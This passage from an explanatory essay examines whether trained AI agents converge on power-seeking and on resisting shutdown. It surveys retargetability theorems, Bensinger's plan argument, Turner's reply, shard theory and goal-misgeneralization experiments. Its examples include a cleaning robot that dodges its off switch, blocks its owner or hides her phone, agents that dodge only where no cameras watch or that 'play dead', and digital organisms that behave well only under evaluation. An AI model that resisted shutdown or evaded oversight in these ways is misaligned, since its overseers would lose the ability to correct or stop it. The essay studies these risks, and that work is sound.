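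Suppose a company trains a robot in a building with ten rooms, one of which is a hallway. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it ends the day in a room the company has chosen, and nothing otherwise. Each morning, someone in the hallway reaches for the switch on the robot's back, and if the robot doesn't dodge, it spends the day there switched off. If the company has chosen any room other than the hallway, the robot earns the reward only on days when it dodges, so training strengthens dodging. If the company has chosen the hallway, a switched-off robot also earns the reward, so training doesn't favour dodging. So at least nine of the ten possible rewards produce a robot that dodges the switch, even if the robots consist entirely of heuristics.

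This is a good reply to the view that instrumental convergence always requires a represented goal. None of the robots works out that staying on is useful. Training made staying on a reflex because it helped the robots get the reward, whichever of the nine rooms the reward was in.

The argument covers much less once the robot leaves the building. In a customer's house with a wall switch by the front door, the robot is in a situation that never occurred in the ten training runs, so no reward ever strengthened or weakened a response to it. Changing the training reward might still change what the robot does at the door, because training also affects behavior in new situations. But the theorem requires that wherever one reward would leave the robot switched off at the wall, the exchanged reward produces a robot that prevents this. Nothing about heuristics guarantees that. Krakovna and Kramar avoid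 the problem by shuffling the goals an agent might have learned instead of the rewards used in training, which again assumes that the agent learned a goal.

Turner and Tadepalli similarly speculate that, after enough training, an advanced AI agent may optimize internally represented goals over its model of the environment, and that different rewards would instil different goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. If so, trained agents would be retargetable toward outcomes that require power, and most reward functions would produce agents that seek it. The proof doesn't require represented goals, but Turner and Tadepalli use them to get from the proof to a forecast about the real world.

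As with the 2021 theorem, nobody picks the setting at random. A company that wanted to be able to switch its robot off easily could choose the one reward in ten that favours staying in the hallway.

### What a training run can discover

In the ten-room building, training can strengthen dodging only if the robot dodges at least once by chance. If the person always reaches the switch, the robot never gets to the kitchen or the library, so moving the reward between them doesn't change what it learns.

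Turner and Tadepalli work through this limit using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are rare, which makes the game hard for AI. They imagine a reward that arrives only at the end and adds up a fixed value for each item the player then holds. They treat the four item values as the adjustable setting and ask whether the trained policy leaves the first room.

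DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to encounter the items outside that room. Changing those items' values therefore has no effect, and DQN never produces a policy that leaves, however the four values are shuffled.

A somewhat better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. A player who stays in the first room ends up with a key or nothing, while one who explores further can also get a sword. If this algorithm trains a policy that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the policy would leave to get the sword. If those two values are swapped, the algorithm trains a policy that leaves. The algorithm is therefore retargetable away from the first room, and at least as many ways of shuffling the values lead to leaving as to staying.

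The Go-Explore algorithm is probably more retargetable still, because it can explore much more of the game, find many more combinations of items, and remember how to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli call their analysis of the game semi-formal. They reason about what the algorithms can do, but they did not run an experiment that shuffled the rewards and counted the resulting policies.

They suspect that this pattern is general. People value a training method partly because it can train agents for many different tasks, which means that they can redirect it. A reward for remaining in the starting position would train almost any agent to stand still. If that reward came at the end of the game instead, only a very capable method would train an agent to finish it. On this account, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were safe to train because they could not learn the complicated sequences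 of actions that would keep them running against their designers' wishes, and better training methods would remove that protection.

That forecast is plausible for tasks in which an agent can discover by chance how to evade people and benefit from doing so. It also suggests preventing robots from successfully evading their switches during training. If none ever succeeds, this argument gives no reason to expect a robot made of heuristics to evade its switch afterwards, however well the training method explores other behaviour, though a robot that plans could still work out how.

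### Random destinations and deadly actions

The theorem also applies to some procedures that nobody would ordinarily describe as seeking anything. If Pac-Man ignores his utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, he survives two times in three under every setting. Because no setting makes death more likely than survival, there is nothing to reverse, and the procedure is trivially retargetable. The same happens in *Montezuma's Revenge* if the procedure picks at random a screen that the player could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then follows a policy that leads to it. If 100 of the possible screens were in the first room and 9,900 were elsewhere, the player would leave the first room 99 percent of the time.

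Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing an outcome at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, and acting at random to turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching the destination takes skill, so a procedure that chooses outcomes at random must be competent, even though it has no preferences among them. Someone who drives to a random address will almost always leave her own street, but it would be odd to conclude that she was trying to get away from it. If somebody had blocked the road, she could have drawn another address. In this theorem, "seeking power" means ending up in positions from which an agent could achieve many things. This is much weaker than Bostrom's claim that agents will pursue such positions because they are useful.

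In a second case, most ways of assigning rewards lead to death. Suppose that at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has five possible actions, and all except climbing down the ladder are fatal. One procedure gives each action a different reward and takes the action with the highest. Five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways, and climbing down gets the highest in only 24 of them, so the player dies in the other 96. Turner and Tadepalli show that a simple learner that tries actions, records their rewards and then repeats the best one is also 4-retargetable over its first action, so it would tend to die here too.

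Now suppose the game stays the same, but the rewards are attached to final outcomes. Climbing down gives access to ten rooms in which the player could end up, and death is a single outcome. If eleven different rewards are shuffled among these eleven outcomes, a player seeking the highest reward should climb down in ten cases out of eleven.

This matters for heuristics, because a heuristic attaches an action to a situation. If training runs differed only in which action they attached to which situation, a count of the possible runs would favour the outcomes that most actions lead to, and in a dangerous place most actions lead to harm. Training tends to produce survival only if the reward depends on consequences and training passes that dependence back to earlier actions. The ten-room building meets both conditions. The argument therefore doesn't require a goal in the network, but it does require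 something that ranks outcomes, which here is the reward function outside the network. Turner and Tadepalli note that procedures retargetable only over actions are less worrying, and also less useful.

### Most plans that succeed

Some people think that even the training process doesn't matter. In a group discussion that Turner later quoted, Zack M. Davis claimed that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, meaning the space of possible plans, and has nothing to do with the psychology of AI. Rob Bensinger had explained the idea at more length in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2023. He thinks the danger of advanced AI lies in any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach, and he calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents".

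Bensinger calls such sequences *plans*, and he counts thoughts and pieces of text as actions. His example of a very hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a technology for running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from every plan that somebody could write down in a formal language, with the draw weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

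- A plan that succeeds at something so difficult usually involves acquiring knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is likelier to succeed if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and remove potential threats.
- Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

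If this is right, it doesn't matter whether the plan came from something with a represented goal. A text generator with no preferences about brains could print the plan, and a group of people could carry it out step by step without understanding it. The plan includes gathering resources because that helps the plan work, so that step would be there whatever process had found the plan.

The argument depends heavily on the condition that "all we know is that it would succeed", as the house with the wall switch shows. If the owner reaches the switch, the floor stays half dirty. So every course of action in which the robot finishes the floor that day includes something that kept her from switching it off. The robot might have blocked her, asked her to wait, or finished before she got there. The rule-follower, which just drives on toward the dirt, is excluded because it usually fails. By considering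 only successes, we exclude the systems that accept being switched off. That is reasonable if developers keep working until they have systems that succeed, but we can't use the argument to draw conclusions about a system whose success we can't take for granted.

Weighting plans by length also makes the claim less obvious. Suppose each extra symbol halves a plan's weight. Adding one particular 20-symbol instruction to seize more resources then makes the plan about a million times less likely to be drawn. Among plans that succeed, the longer version is more common than the original only if the instruction multiplies the chance of success by more than a million, which is impossible if the original succeeds even once in a million attempts. Bensinger could reply that short plans for such a difficult task fail far more often than that, or that there are a great many ways to write such an instruction.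 Either could be true, but he doesn't establish it. One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* also didn't see why lethal plans should dominate when plans are selected only for success.

Bensinger also needs a reason to think that AI systems will resemble randomly sampled plans. He argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems more like these than like the plans a civilization of brilliant humans would make, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks people feel safe around ambitious plans because the plans they know are weak, or because the planners are human and share the elaborate mental machinery that evolution gave everyone. He expects AI systems to lack that machinery, even if they are trained to imitate people, because a system can model humans well without working like them.

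The same discussion contains several objections to this step. Pope thought Bensinger misunderstood how training chooses among networks that fit the data. He also thought the human case was evidence against Bensinger, since evolution was a search process too and did not produce creatures whose plans look random. He pointed out that any process for generating plans can be described as random sampling with some weighting, so Bensinger would need to specify the weighting and explain how it differs from the one behind human learning. Another participant argued that language models pick up much of how people think because they learn from human writing. Somebody more sympathetic to Bensinger suggested dropping the talk of random plans and arguing instead that large networks will draw their plans from a very different distribution than people do. That version is clearer, and it makes clear that the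 conclusion depends on a claim about AI systems.

Richard Ngo objected that agents which try to achieve goals were exactly what worried him, and that it was wrong to tell newcomers that this was a misconception. A commenter defended Bensinger by saying that instrumental convergence is a property of problems, and that missing this causes a lot of confusion. Ngo and the commenter may be answering different questions. The structure of a problem can explain why resources would help to solve it, which is the part of Bostrom's thesis that concerns usefulness, but Ngo is asking what would make a system acquire them.

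### Turner's reply

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can work and what it takes to carry them out. But he argues that a prediction about an AI system always requires a claim about how the system picks one plan over another.

Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence from what he calls *success-conditioned convergence*. Instrumental convergence is about most *goals* an AI might have, whereas success-conditioned convergence is Bensinger's claim that most *plans* that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Someone could accept one and reject the other, because most goals might favour gaining power even if many plans for brain emulation were safe.

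Turner then imagines a function that takes in the set of possible plans and returns the one an AI will carry out. People who place the danger in the task, he says, are quietly assuming a function of this kind:

f(Plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success.

Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 90 percent chance of working and the best safe one has a 70 percent chance. This function returns the dangerous plan. A function that considers only safe plans returns the safe one and succeeds less often. Turner calls the difference in success, here 20 percentage points, the *alignment tax*. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on the AI. If no safe plan existed, the danger would come from the task, and if safe plans worked as well as dangerous ones, all of the danger would come from how the AI chooses. Turner thinks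 most cases lie in between.

Drawing plans at random doesn't avoid the problem, because weighting plans by length and keeping the ones that succeed is itself a way of choosing plans. Turner sees no reason to treat it as the neutral one. An AI with an aversion to lying will settle on a different plan from an AI that hates people. He applies the same reasoning to his own theorem with Tadepalli, which assumes that an agent's choices respond to its setting in a particular way. A procedure that always chooses death shows no convergence on survival, even though it faces the same world as the others.

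Turner does not claim that an AI needs a represented goal. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how the AI computes its next action, including heuristics. A network of reinforced habits has a psychology in this sense, because its habits determine which plans it generates. His essay therefore rules out an argument from plans alone, but it leaves open whether habits could produce the convergent behaviour.

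He also accepts that a weaker version of Bensinger's view could be true. Training that pushes hard for success might, by default, produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. Bensinger's own position is close to this. He says that a safe AI would need machinery that selects from a much narrower range of plans, still powerful but far less dangerous, which implies that how a system selects its plans matters. The two disagree mainly about how hard it would be to build such a system.

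### Gas in two containers

Commenters online dispute how much Turner's essay proves. One observed that Turner's "psychology" amounts to a probability distribution over policies. A rule such as "never take an unsafe action" gives some policies zero probability but does not specify what happens inside the network. This fits Turner's broad definition of "psychology" and confirms that his argument requires neither planning nor a represented goal.

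In a separate reply, a commenter granted that, in principle, everything depends on what kind of AI people build, but thought this might matter little in practice. The commenter compared this to someone closing a sliding door between two equal containers of gas. She will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, and the obvious explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles would put that many there. With only 10,000 particles, fewer than one arrangement in 10^22 is that uneven. In principle, she could track every particle and move the door rapidly to let them through in only one direction. But nobody closes a door like that, so the space of arrangements explains the result well enough. Perhaps the space of plans similarly explains why an AI that succeeded at brain emulation would kill people.

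Turner replied that it was still wrong to blame the space of plans rather than the way people generate plans from it. The critic who made the gas comparison thought either description could be acceptable, and did not claim the two cases were actually alike. The critic objected that Turner had shown only that a process could favour safe plans, which is much weaker than showing that real processes do.

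The complaint is fair, but the analogy also needs support. Counting arrangements works for gas because the particles' collisions mix them thoroughly and an ordinary door does nothing to sort them. Training does sort, as the networks that learned addition show. Developers also train language models on human writing and reward them for answers that people approve of, and both affect which plans the models are likely to produce. This sorting could easily be too weak, or could favour plans that merely look safe to the people checking them. Finding out requires examining what training strengthens, because the number of dangerous plans can't answer the question.

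## The view that reinforced habits can do it without goals

A robot can earn almost any reward a developer might choose more easily if it stays switched on and keeps its battery charged. Training therefore strengthens whatever behavior keeps the robot on and charged. The robot could end up with habits of protecting itself and gathering resources without having any goals, because it would not need to work out why those habits are useful.

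### Convergence during training

Suppose a company trains one robot on twenty chores. During each chore, someone reaches for the off switch on its back while it still has work worth 6 points to do. At first the robot dodges roughly at random, half the time. If it dodges, it finishes the work and earns the 6 points. Otherwise it earns nothing more. A common type of training algorithm compares each result with the average, which here is 3 points. Dodging scores 3 points above average and staying put scores 3 below, so the algorithm makes dodging more likely.

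The algorithm strengthens wiping only when the chore is to wipe the table, and pouring only when the chore is to water the plants, but it strengthens dodging during both. If one of the twenty chores is to stay in the corner, being switched off during that chore doesn't reduce the robot's reward, but training on the other nineteen still strengthens dodging. Convergence here builds up within a single robot, rather than across separate robots each trained on its own reward, as in the ten-room building.

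Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument about acquiring resources. They note that training can reinforce a tendency that doesn't help on every task, since a network could learn it along with narrow exceptions. They also expect that whatever helps on many training tasks will usually help after deployment, for roughly the same reasons. They are writing about reinforced goals, which a network would plan toward, but training can strengthen a reflex in the same way.

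A planner has to work out that staying on is useful each time the question comes up. A habit of staying on forms because staying on led to rewards in training, and it then runs whenever its cue appears, whether or not it is still useful. If the owner reaches for the switch on the robot's back when the floor is already spotless, a planner whose only goal is a clean floor today has no reason to resist. The dodger has no goal, but it is harder to switch off in this case because it learned in training to drive away from hands reaching for its switch.

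Imitation could produce similar habits. Human writing is full of people who try to stay alive and get rich, and a network trained to continue such writing may reproduce what they do. These people often had reasons, but the network could copy their behaviour without sharing those reasons. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, argue that a language model with little further training probably has no intentions of its own, and that it seeks power only when simulating a character who does.

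Gunter and colleagues suspect that a language model playing a power-seeking character is less dangerous than a power-seeking system that uses a language model to pursue goals. One reason is that the model is copying human power-seeking, which the world already has to deal with. The other is that the character has no particular tie to the real world, so if the text hints that the scene is fictional, the model will probably continue the fiction. The second reason seems weaker when other software turns the model's text into real actions, an exception they allow for.

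### Bacteria and digital organisms

Bacteria can seek resources without representing a goal. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a more or less random direction. Receptors on its surface detect certain nutrients, and its chemistry in effect compares their current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble.

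Suppose a bacterium's runs last 1.5 seconds when it is heading toward food and 1 second when it is heading away, and both directions are equally common. For every 2.5 seconds of swimming, it gets closer to the food by the distance it swims in half a second, so it approaches at a fifth of its swimming speed. It does this without a map, a destination or a prediction. Its chemical memory records only how much food there was a moment ago, not a target level like the temperature set on a thermostat's dial.

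Omohundro counted bacteria among the things with his "drives", and *E. coli* does behave as if it seeks resources. Evolution shaped this behavior, much as training shapes a network's, by preserving bacteria whose tumbling happened to bring them to food. But *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that its receptors detect and that it can't digest, so a biologist who knew only that it "wants food" would predict its behavior wrongly in these cases.

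Selection can also produce behaviour that looks much more cunning. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The programs evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. We can explain this without supposing that the programs had a goal of surviving the test, because those that behaved differently under evaluation left more copies.

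### Keys, shields and trees

The keys-and-chests experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is close to a direct test of whether a learned habit persists after it stops being useful. The network earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The researchers trained the network on randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current picture of the game.

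In a training maze with, for example, three keys and six chests, it makes sense to collect every key because each one opens another chest. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the agent needs only three keys, but it still went out of its way to collect all six before opening the last chest. The detour took time and so lowered its discounted reward. The researchers suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because they were more frequent targets than chests and were associated with reward in training.

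The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect them. This suggests that it had a reflex toward keys, not a represented goal of holding many of them. An agent that represented how many keys it held would presumably have counted those keys as its own, although a planner that misread the screen could make the same mistake.

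*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment that is closer to self-preservation. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield never earns points. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

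Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps had experienced play after the monsters were gone, and at that stage they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. In this case, a few more kinds of situation in training were enough to make the habit depend on whether monsters were present. The behaviour of the agent trained on short games fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

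In the same paper's tree-harvesting experiment, the agent's chopping habit destroyed the trees it depended on. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees on a grid, where new trees grow faster when more are left standing and very slowly when none are. It learns as it goes, in a world that never resets, and the researchers ran 256 copies of this world at once. They measured the agent's tendency to chop with an "affinity" score, which is about 0 for an agent that moves at random and about 1 for one that chops as fast as it can.

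At first the agent rarely chopped anything, and there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, so training kept strengthening the tendency to chop. It then went on chopping when only one to three trees were left, and most of the 256 worlds lost all their trees. A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chop readily when there were more, which kept most worlds at six to nine trees. With the slowest rate of regrowth set to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees and could not recover.

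This is a less direct case of instrumental convergence than the keys, because chopping is itself rewarded. But it shows that a habit of taking resources can build up while taking more always increases reward, and persist after it no longer does. Further training fixed the problem, but only after the damage was done, and only in worlds where trees could grow back.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner have tried to explain how reinforced habits could produce something like values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their proposal that human values consist of *shards*, "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke.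 This forms a shard that makes similar thoughts more likely in similar circumstances.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the proposal to reinforcement-learning agents in general, not just people, and discusses how an agent's history of reinforcement shapes the values it learns. LessWrong's *shard theory* entry locates shards in a network's circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations.

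Pope and Turner use the example of a baby that learns to drink juice. It starts with a reflex to grab juice it can see. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it. Reinforcement then makes the baby more likely to turn around when juice is behind it. After many such episodes, it might learn a rule like "make any movement predicted to bring juice into view". When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as competing, with each bidding for the plans it favours. Neuroscientists describe decisions in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in much the same way. One brain region promotes mating and another promotes fleeing, and the strongest signal controls the muscles.

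If this is right, a robot could have one shard for charging and another for avoiding hands, without any overall aim of staying in operation. The two could conflict, for instance if someone stood next to the charger. But the baby's last rule already includes a prediction about the results of a movement. Shard theory therefore covers more than networks of simple reflexes, and anyone who uses it to argue that reflexes alone are enough has to say which stage of the baby's learning they mean.

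Richard Ngo objected in an online discussion that shard theory, taken literally, adds little to the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo thought the framework would be more useful if it described a spectrum from heuristic to agent, in which simple heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts. For example, a person's habits of caring about others might develop into a utilitarian outlook that governs most of her choices. He thought shard theory's advocates were so determined to reject the picture of an AI as a perfect maximizer that they neglected how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

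Another participant said more bluntly that the theory begins with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another, but leaves out what happens in between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, though he pointed out that he had written about the question. He also replied that he had meant interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence, not a collection of shallow statistical rules. He had since turned to experiments, including his work on the maze agent.

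Ngo's objection matters here because predictions are hardest to make in the middle of the spectrum. A robot whose rule is "if the battery is low, go to the charger" will keep returning to the charger even when it is broken. A robot whose rule is "if a movement is predicted to lead to a charger, make it" might open the cupboard where the spare is, provided it can predict what opening the cupboard will lead to. Neither robot ranks whole outcomes as the planner does, but the second will find many more ways to stay charged.

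### What habits miss

A writer on shard theory illustrates what people gain by understanding a habit. A camper hears crunching sounds at night in a forest and is instantly on guard, without knowing why. The reflex may save her from a predator, but it works only when she hears the sounds. Once she realizes that it protects her from being surprised, she can take precautions that the reflex alone would not lead her to take, such as camping away from a noisy waterfall, watching for movement in the grass, and teaching her child to do the same.

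A robot with a habit of dodging hands is in the same position as the camper before she thought about it. It can be very good at dodging, but the habit doesn't lead it to keep its back to the wall, disable the switch at night or charge up before the owner gets home. Each of these would need its own habit, which training would have to reward separately.

The process that creates habits of evading shutdown can also create habits of accepting it. In the example with twenty chores, evading was worth 6 points, so a bonus of 8 points for letting the hand reach the switch would reverse the effect. If the robot still dodged half the time, the average score would be 7. Staying put would score 8, so the algorithm would strengthen it. The company would need a larger bonus if the robot had more work left to lose. It would also have to watch for robots that might learn to attract people's hands to get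 the bonus.

### When compliance carries over

A habit of accepting shutdown is useful only if it persists from training to deployment. Gunter and colleagues ask when an agent known to shut down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and prove two results.

The result that suits habits best applies to a fixed policy and doesn't require a reward function. It represents each situation as a point in a space, such as the space of a network's internal activations. It also requires a limit, *b*, on how quickly the probabilities of the agent's actions can change as a point moves, so the agent can't react completely differently to two almost identical situations. In the new setting, each point has moved slightly and the transition probabilities have changed slightly. The overall size of the change is

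½ × (number of states) × *b* × (total movement of the points) + (total change in the transition probabilities).

For small enough changes, the probability that the agent eventually shuts down falls by less than this size multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent could still reach shutdown, and it reflects how long the agent tends to stay in them. If there is only one such state, and the agent shuts down from it with a probability of 10 percent at each step, λ is 0.9. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is then 10 × 11, or 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 1.1 percentage points. If the agent shuts down with a probability of only 1 percent at each step, the multiplier is 100 × 101, or 10,100. The limit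 for the same change is then 101 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

So compliance can't collapse after an arbitrarily small change, whatever the agent does or doesn't represent. But Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorem allows may be too small to matter in practice. It might cover a slightly dimmer room, but almost certainly not moving the switch from the robot's back to the wall. Developers can measure the distance between a model's representations of testing and deployment, but Gunter and colleagues expect that distance to grow, and the guarantee to weaken, as language models become more capable of telling the two apart.

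The other result covers all near-optimal policies for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum takes at most *N* steps on average to shut down. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum takes at most *N* + 1 steps on average. Two states count as similar if each action brings a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves similar. This result also requires that no ordinary state in the new environment be too similar to shutdown.

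Without that condition, an agent can "play dead". For example, it might enter a state where it sits still and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting out at each step. The state looks very much like shutdown, but the agent leaves it after a thousand steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that replacing the route to shutdown with such a state barely changes the environment by their measure, yet no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down. They compare this to the behaviour of digital organisms.

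Both results also set a weak standard for accepting shutdown, because the agent only has to shut down eventually. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down at each step would meet this standard, even though it would run for a thousand steps on average and could resist its owner throughout.

### What the cleaning robot's habits could do

The dodger could still do damage in a customer's house. If it avoids every hand near its back, the owner can't stop it when it is about to knock over a candle. A robot that trained where chargers were scarce might learn to occupy any free charger it sees, and a hospital that bought forty of them might have none left for other equipment. The company sells copies of one network, so the robots in every building would have the same habit. As with the trees, they could exhaust a shared resource before anyone retrained them.

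Habits can also look like concealment. Suppose the company penalizes dodging during training but notices it only in rooms with cameras. Training then discourages dodging in those rooms and still rewards it everywhere else. Ngo and colleagues point out that a network can exploit gaps in supervision this way without planning, because it only has to detect that training rewards different behaviour in different circumstances.

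A robot that keeps learning after the company sells it could acquire new habits in the house. One evening it might be cleaning in front of the wall switch when the owner comes to turn the robot off. If she gives up, it cleans more floor and earns more reward, and the algorithm makes it more likely to clean there the next time she approaches. After enough evenings, it could have a reliable habit of blocking her, although it never worked out what the switch does. This depends on early attempts succeeding by chance and on the owner putting up with them.

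Planning seems necessary when the robot has to succeed on the first attempt, or when a series of steps is useful only once it is complete. Suppose the owner buys an app that can switch the robot off for good. To prevent this, the robot would have to find her phone and push it under the sofa before she first used the app. The robot has never earned reward for anything similar, and finding the phone doesn't help unless the robot also hides it. A network trained on human writing might have learned the idea from a story about a robot that hides a phone. But if the phone didn't fit under the sofa, the network would need to have learned another hiding place from a story, or be able to work one out.

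## What small trained agents show

The cleaning robots are imaginary, so we can stipulate what is inside them. Researchers have also trained real networks on small games, where they can move the reward, watch where the network goes, and then examine and edit its internal activity. Some of these networks competently head for the wrong thing. Do they contain goals, and do they plan? Unlike PlaNet, none of them was built with separate parts for planning, so any planning they do must have come from training.

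### Coins, corners and colours

In CoinRun, the video game in Krakovna and Kramar's example, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which an agent was trained on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, against a wall. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles well, so this wasn't a failure of capability.

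The coin may still have had some influence on the agent. The researchers compared the agent with a policy that cannot see the coin and gets it only by bumping into it, and the agent missed the coin less often. When just 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it far less often.

Similarly, in a maze experiment, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Location couldn't have guided it there, so it must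 have responded to the colour.

We can describe all of this behaviour as pursuing a goal, such as reaching the right-hand end, but a reflex like "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would also take an agent past the coin. These networks have no memory, so they can't store a plan from one step to the next, though they could in principle work out a new one from each picture. The paper states that it does not demonstrate or address learned optimization inside the network.

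### Weighing a goal against reflexes

The paper does offer a way to decide whether behaviour looks goal-directed. It adapts the agents-and-devices measure, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. An *agent* pursues some goal, while a *device* follows a fixed table of reactions. Either explanation of a path covers many possibilities, so the method averages over them:

p_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

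p_device(path) = Σ P(path | table) × P(table)

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agent/(p_agent + p_device).

Suppose a walker on an open grid of 100 squares goes five squares up and five to the right, in some order. One explanation is that the walker had a goal square, equally likely to be any of the 100, and chose at random among the 252 shortest routes to it. The probability of this exact path is then 1 in 25,200. If the walker instead chose each of the ten moves at random from four directions, the probability is 1 in 4^10, or about 1 in a million. The path is about 42 times as likely under the goal explanation, so if the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the walker had a goal is about 98 percent.

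The researchers tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were to reach particular squares, and the devices could react only to the kind of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. Both explanations allowed for random errors. In the table, a lower score means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Path | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of agent |
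|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path crosses a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are negative logarithms, so the gap of 15.1 in the top row makes the goal explanation more than three million times as probable. The method also separates a wrong goal from a loss of capability. It still counts a walker that heads for the old location as an agent, but not one that wanders until it happens on a memorized route.

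The paths came from short scripts rather than the trained networks, and the calculation uses only the path. A lookup table listing the right direction for every square would trace the same routes and get the same scores as a planner. The method can therefore detect that an agent behaves as if it had a goal, but not what produced the behaviour. The researchers add that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

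### Three descriptions of one CoinRun agent

Each of these agents has a policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. If the network has a goal, the critic might seem the obvious place to look for it.

In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference across 950 images. So the critic had also learned the wrong thing, though it was different from what the policy had learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. An agent that sought high estimates would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but this agent kept moving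 right all 114 times it reached the wall.

In training, "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "move right" all fit equally well. The reward depended on the coin, the critic's estimates tracked the wall, and the policy moved right. The critic therefore can't be treated as a record of the agent's goal, though the policy might still encode one.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came across some evidence about what the policy does encode. They trained their own CoinRun agent and let it hand control to an expert trained with coins in random places. In one set-up, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and did worse than an agent that asked at random times.

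To find out how well a request rule could do, they trained separate networks on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. A network that received the game image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. Another was given only the agent's activations from just before its output. It called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin visible and 13.4 percent without one, and tended to do so near ledges, apparently because the only useful information it had was about the terrain.

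Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since a second network might fail to use information that is there, and earlier layers might represent a coin that later ones drop. The agent in the original study may also have been different, since it missed the coin less often than a policy blind to the coin would. But if they are right, their agent wasn't weighing the coin against the right-hand end and preferring the latter, because it didn't represent the coin. This makes a reflex the simpler explanation, although the agent could still represent the right-hand end as a place to reach.

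### Eleven channels for cheese

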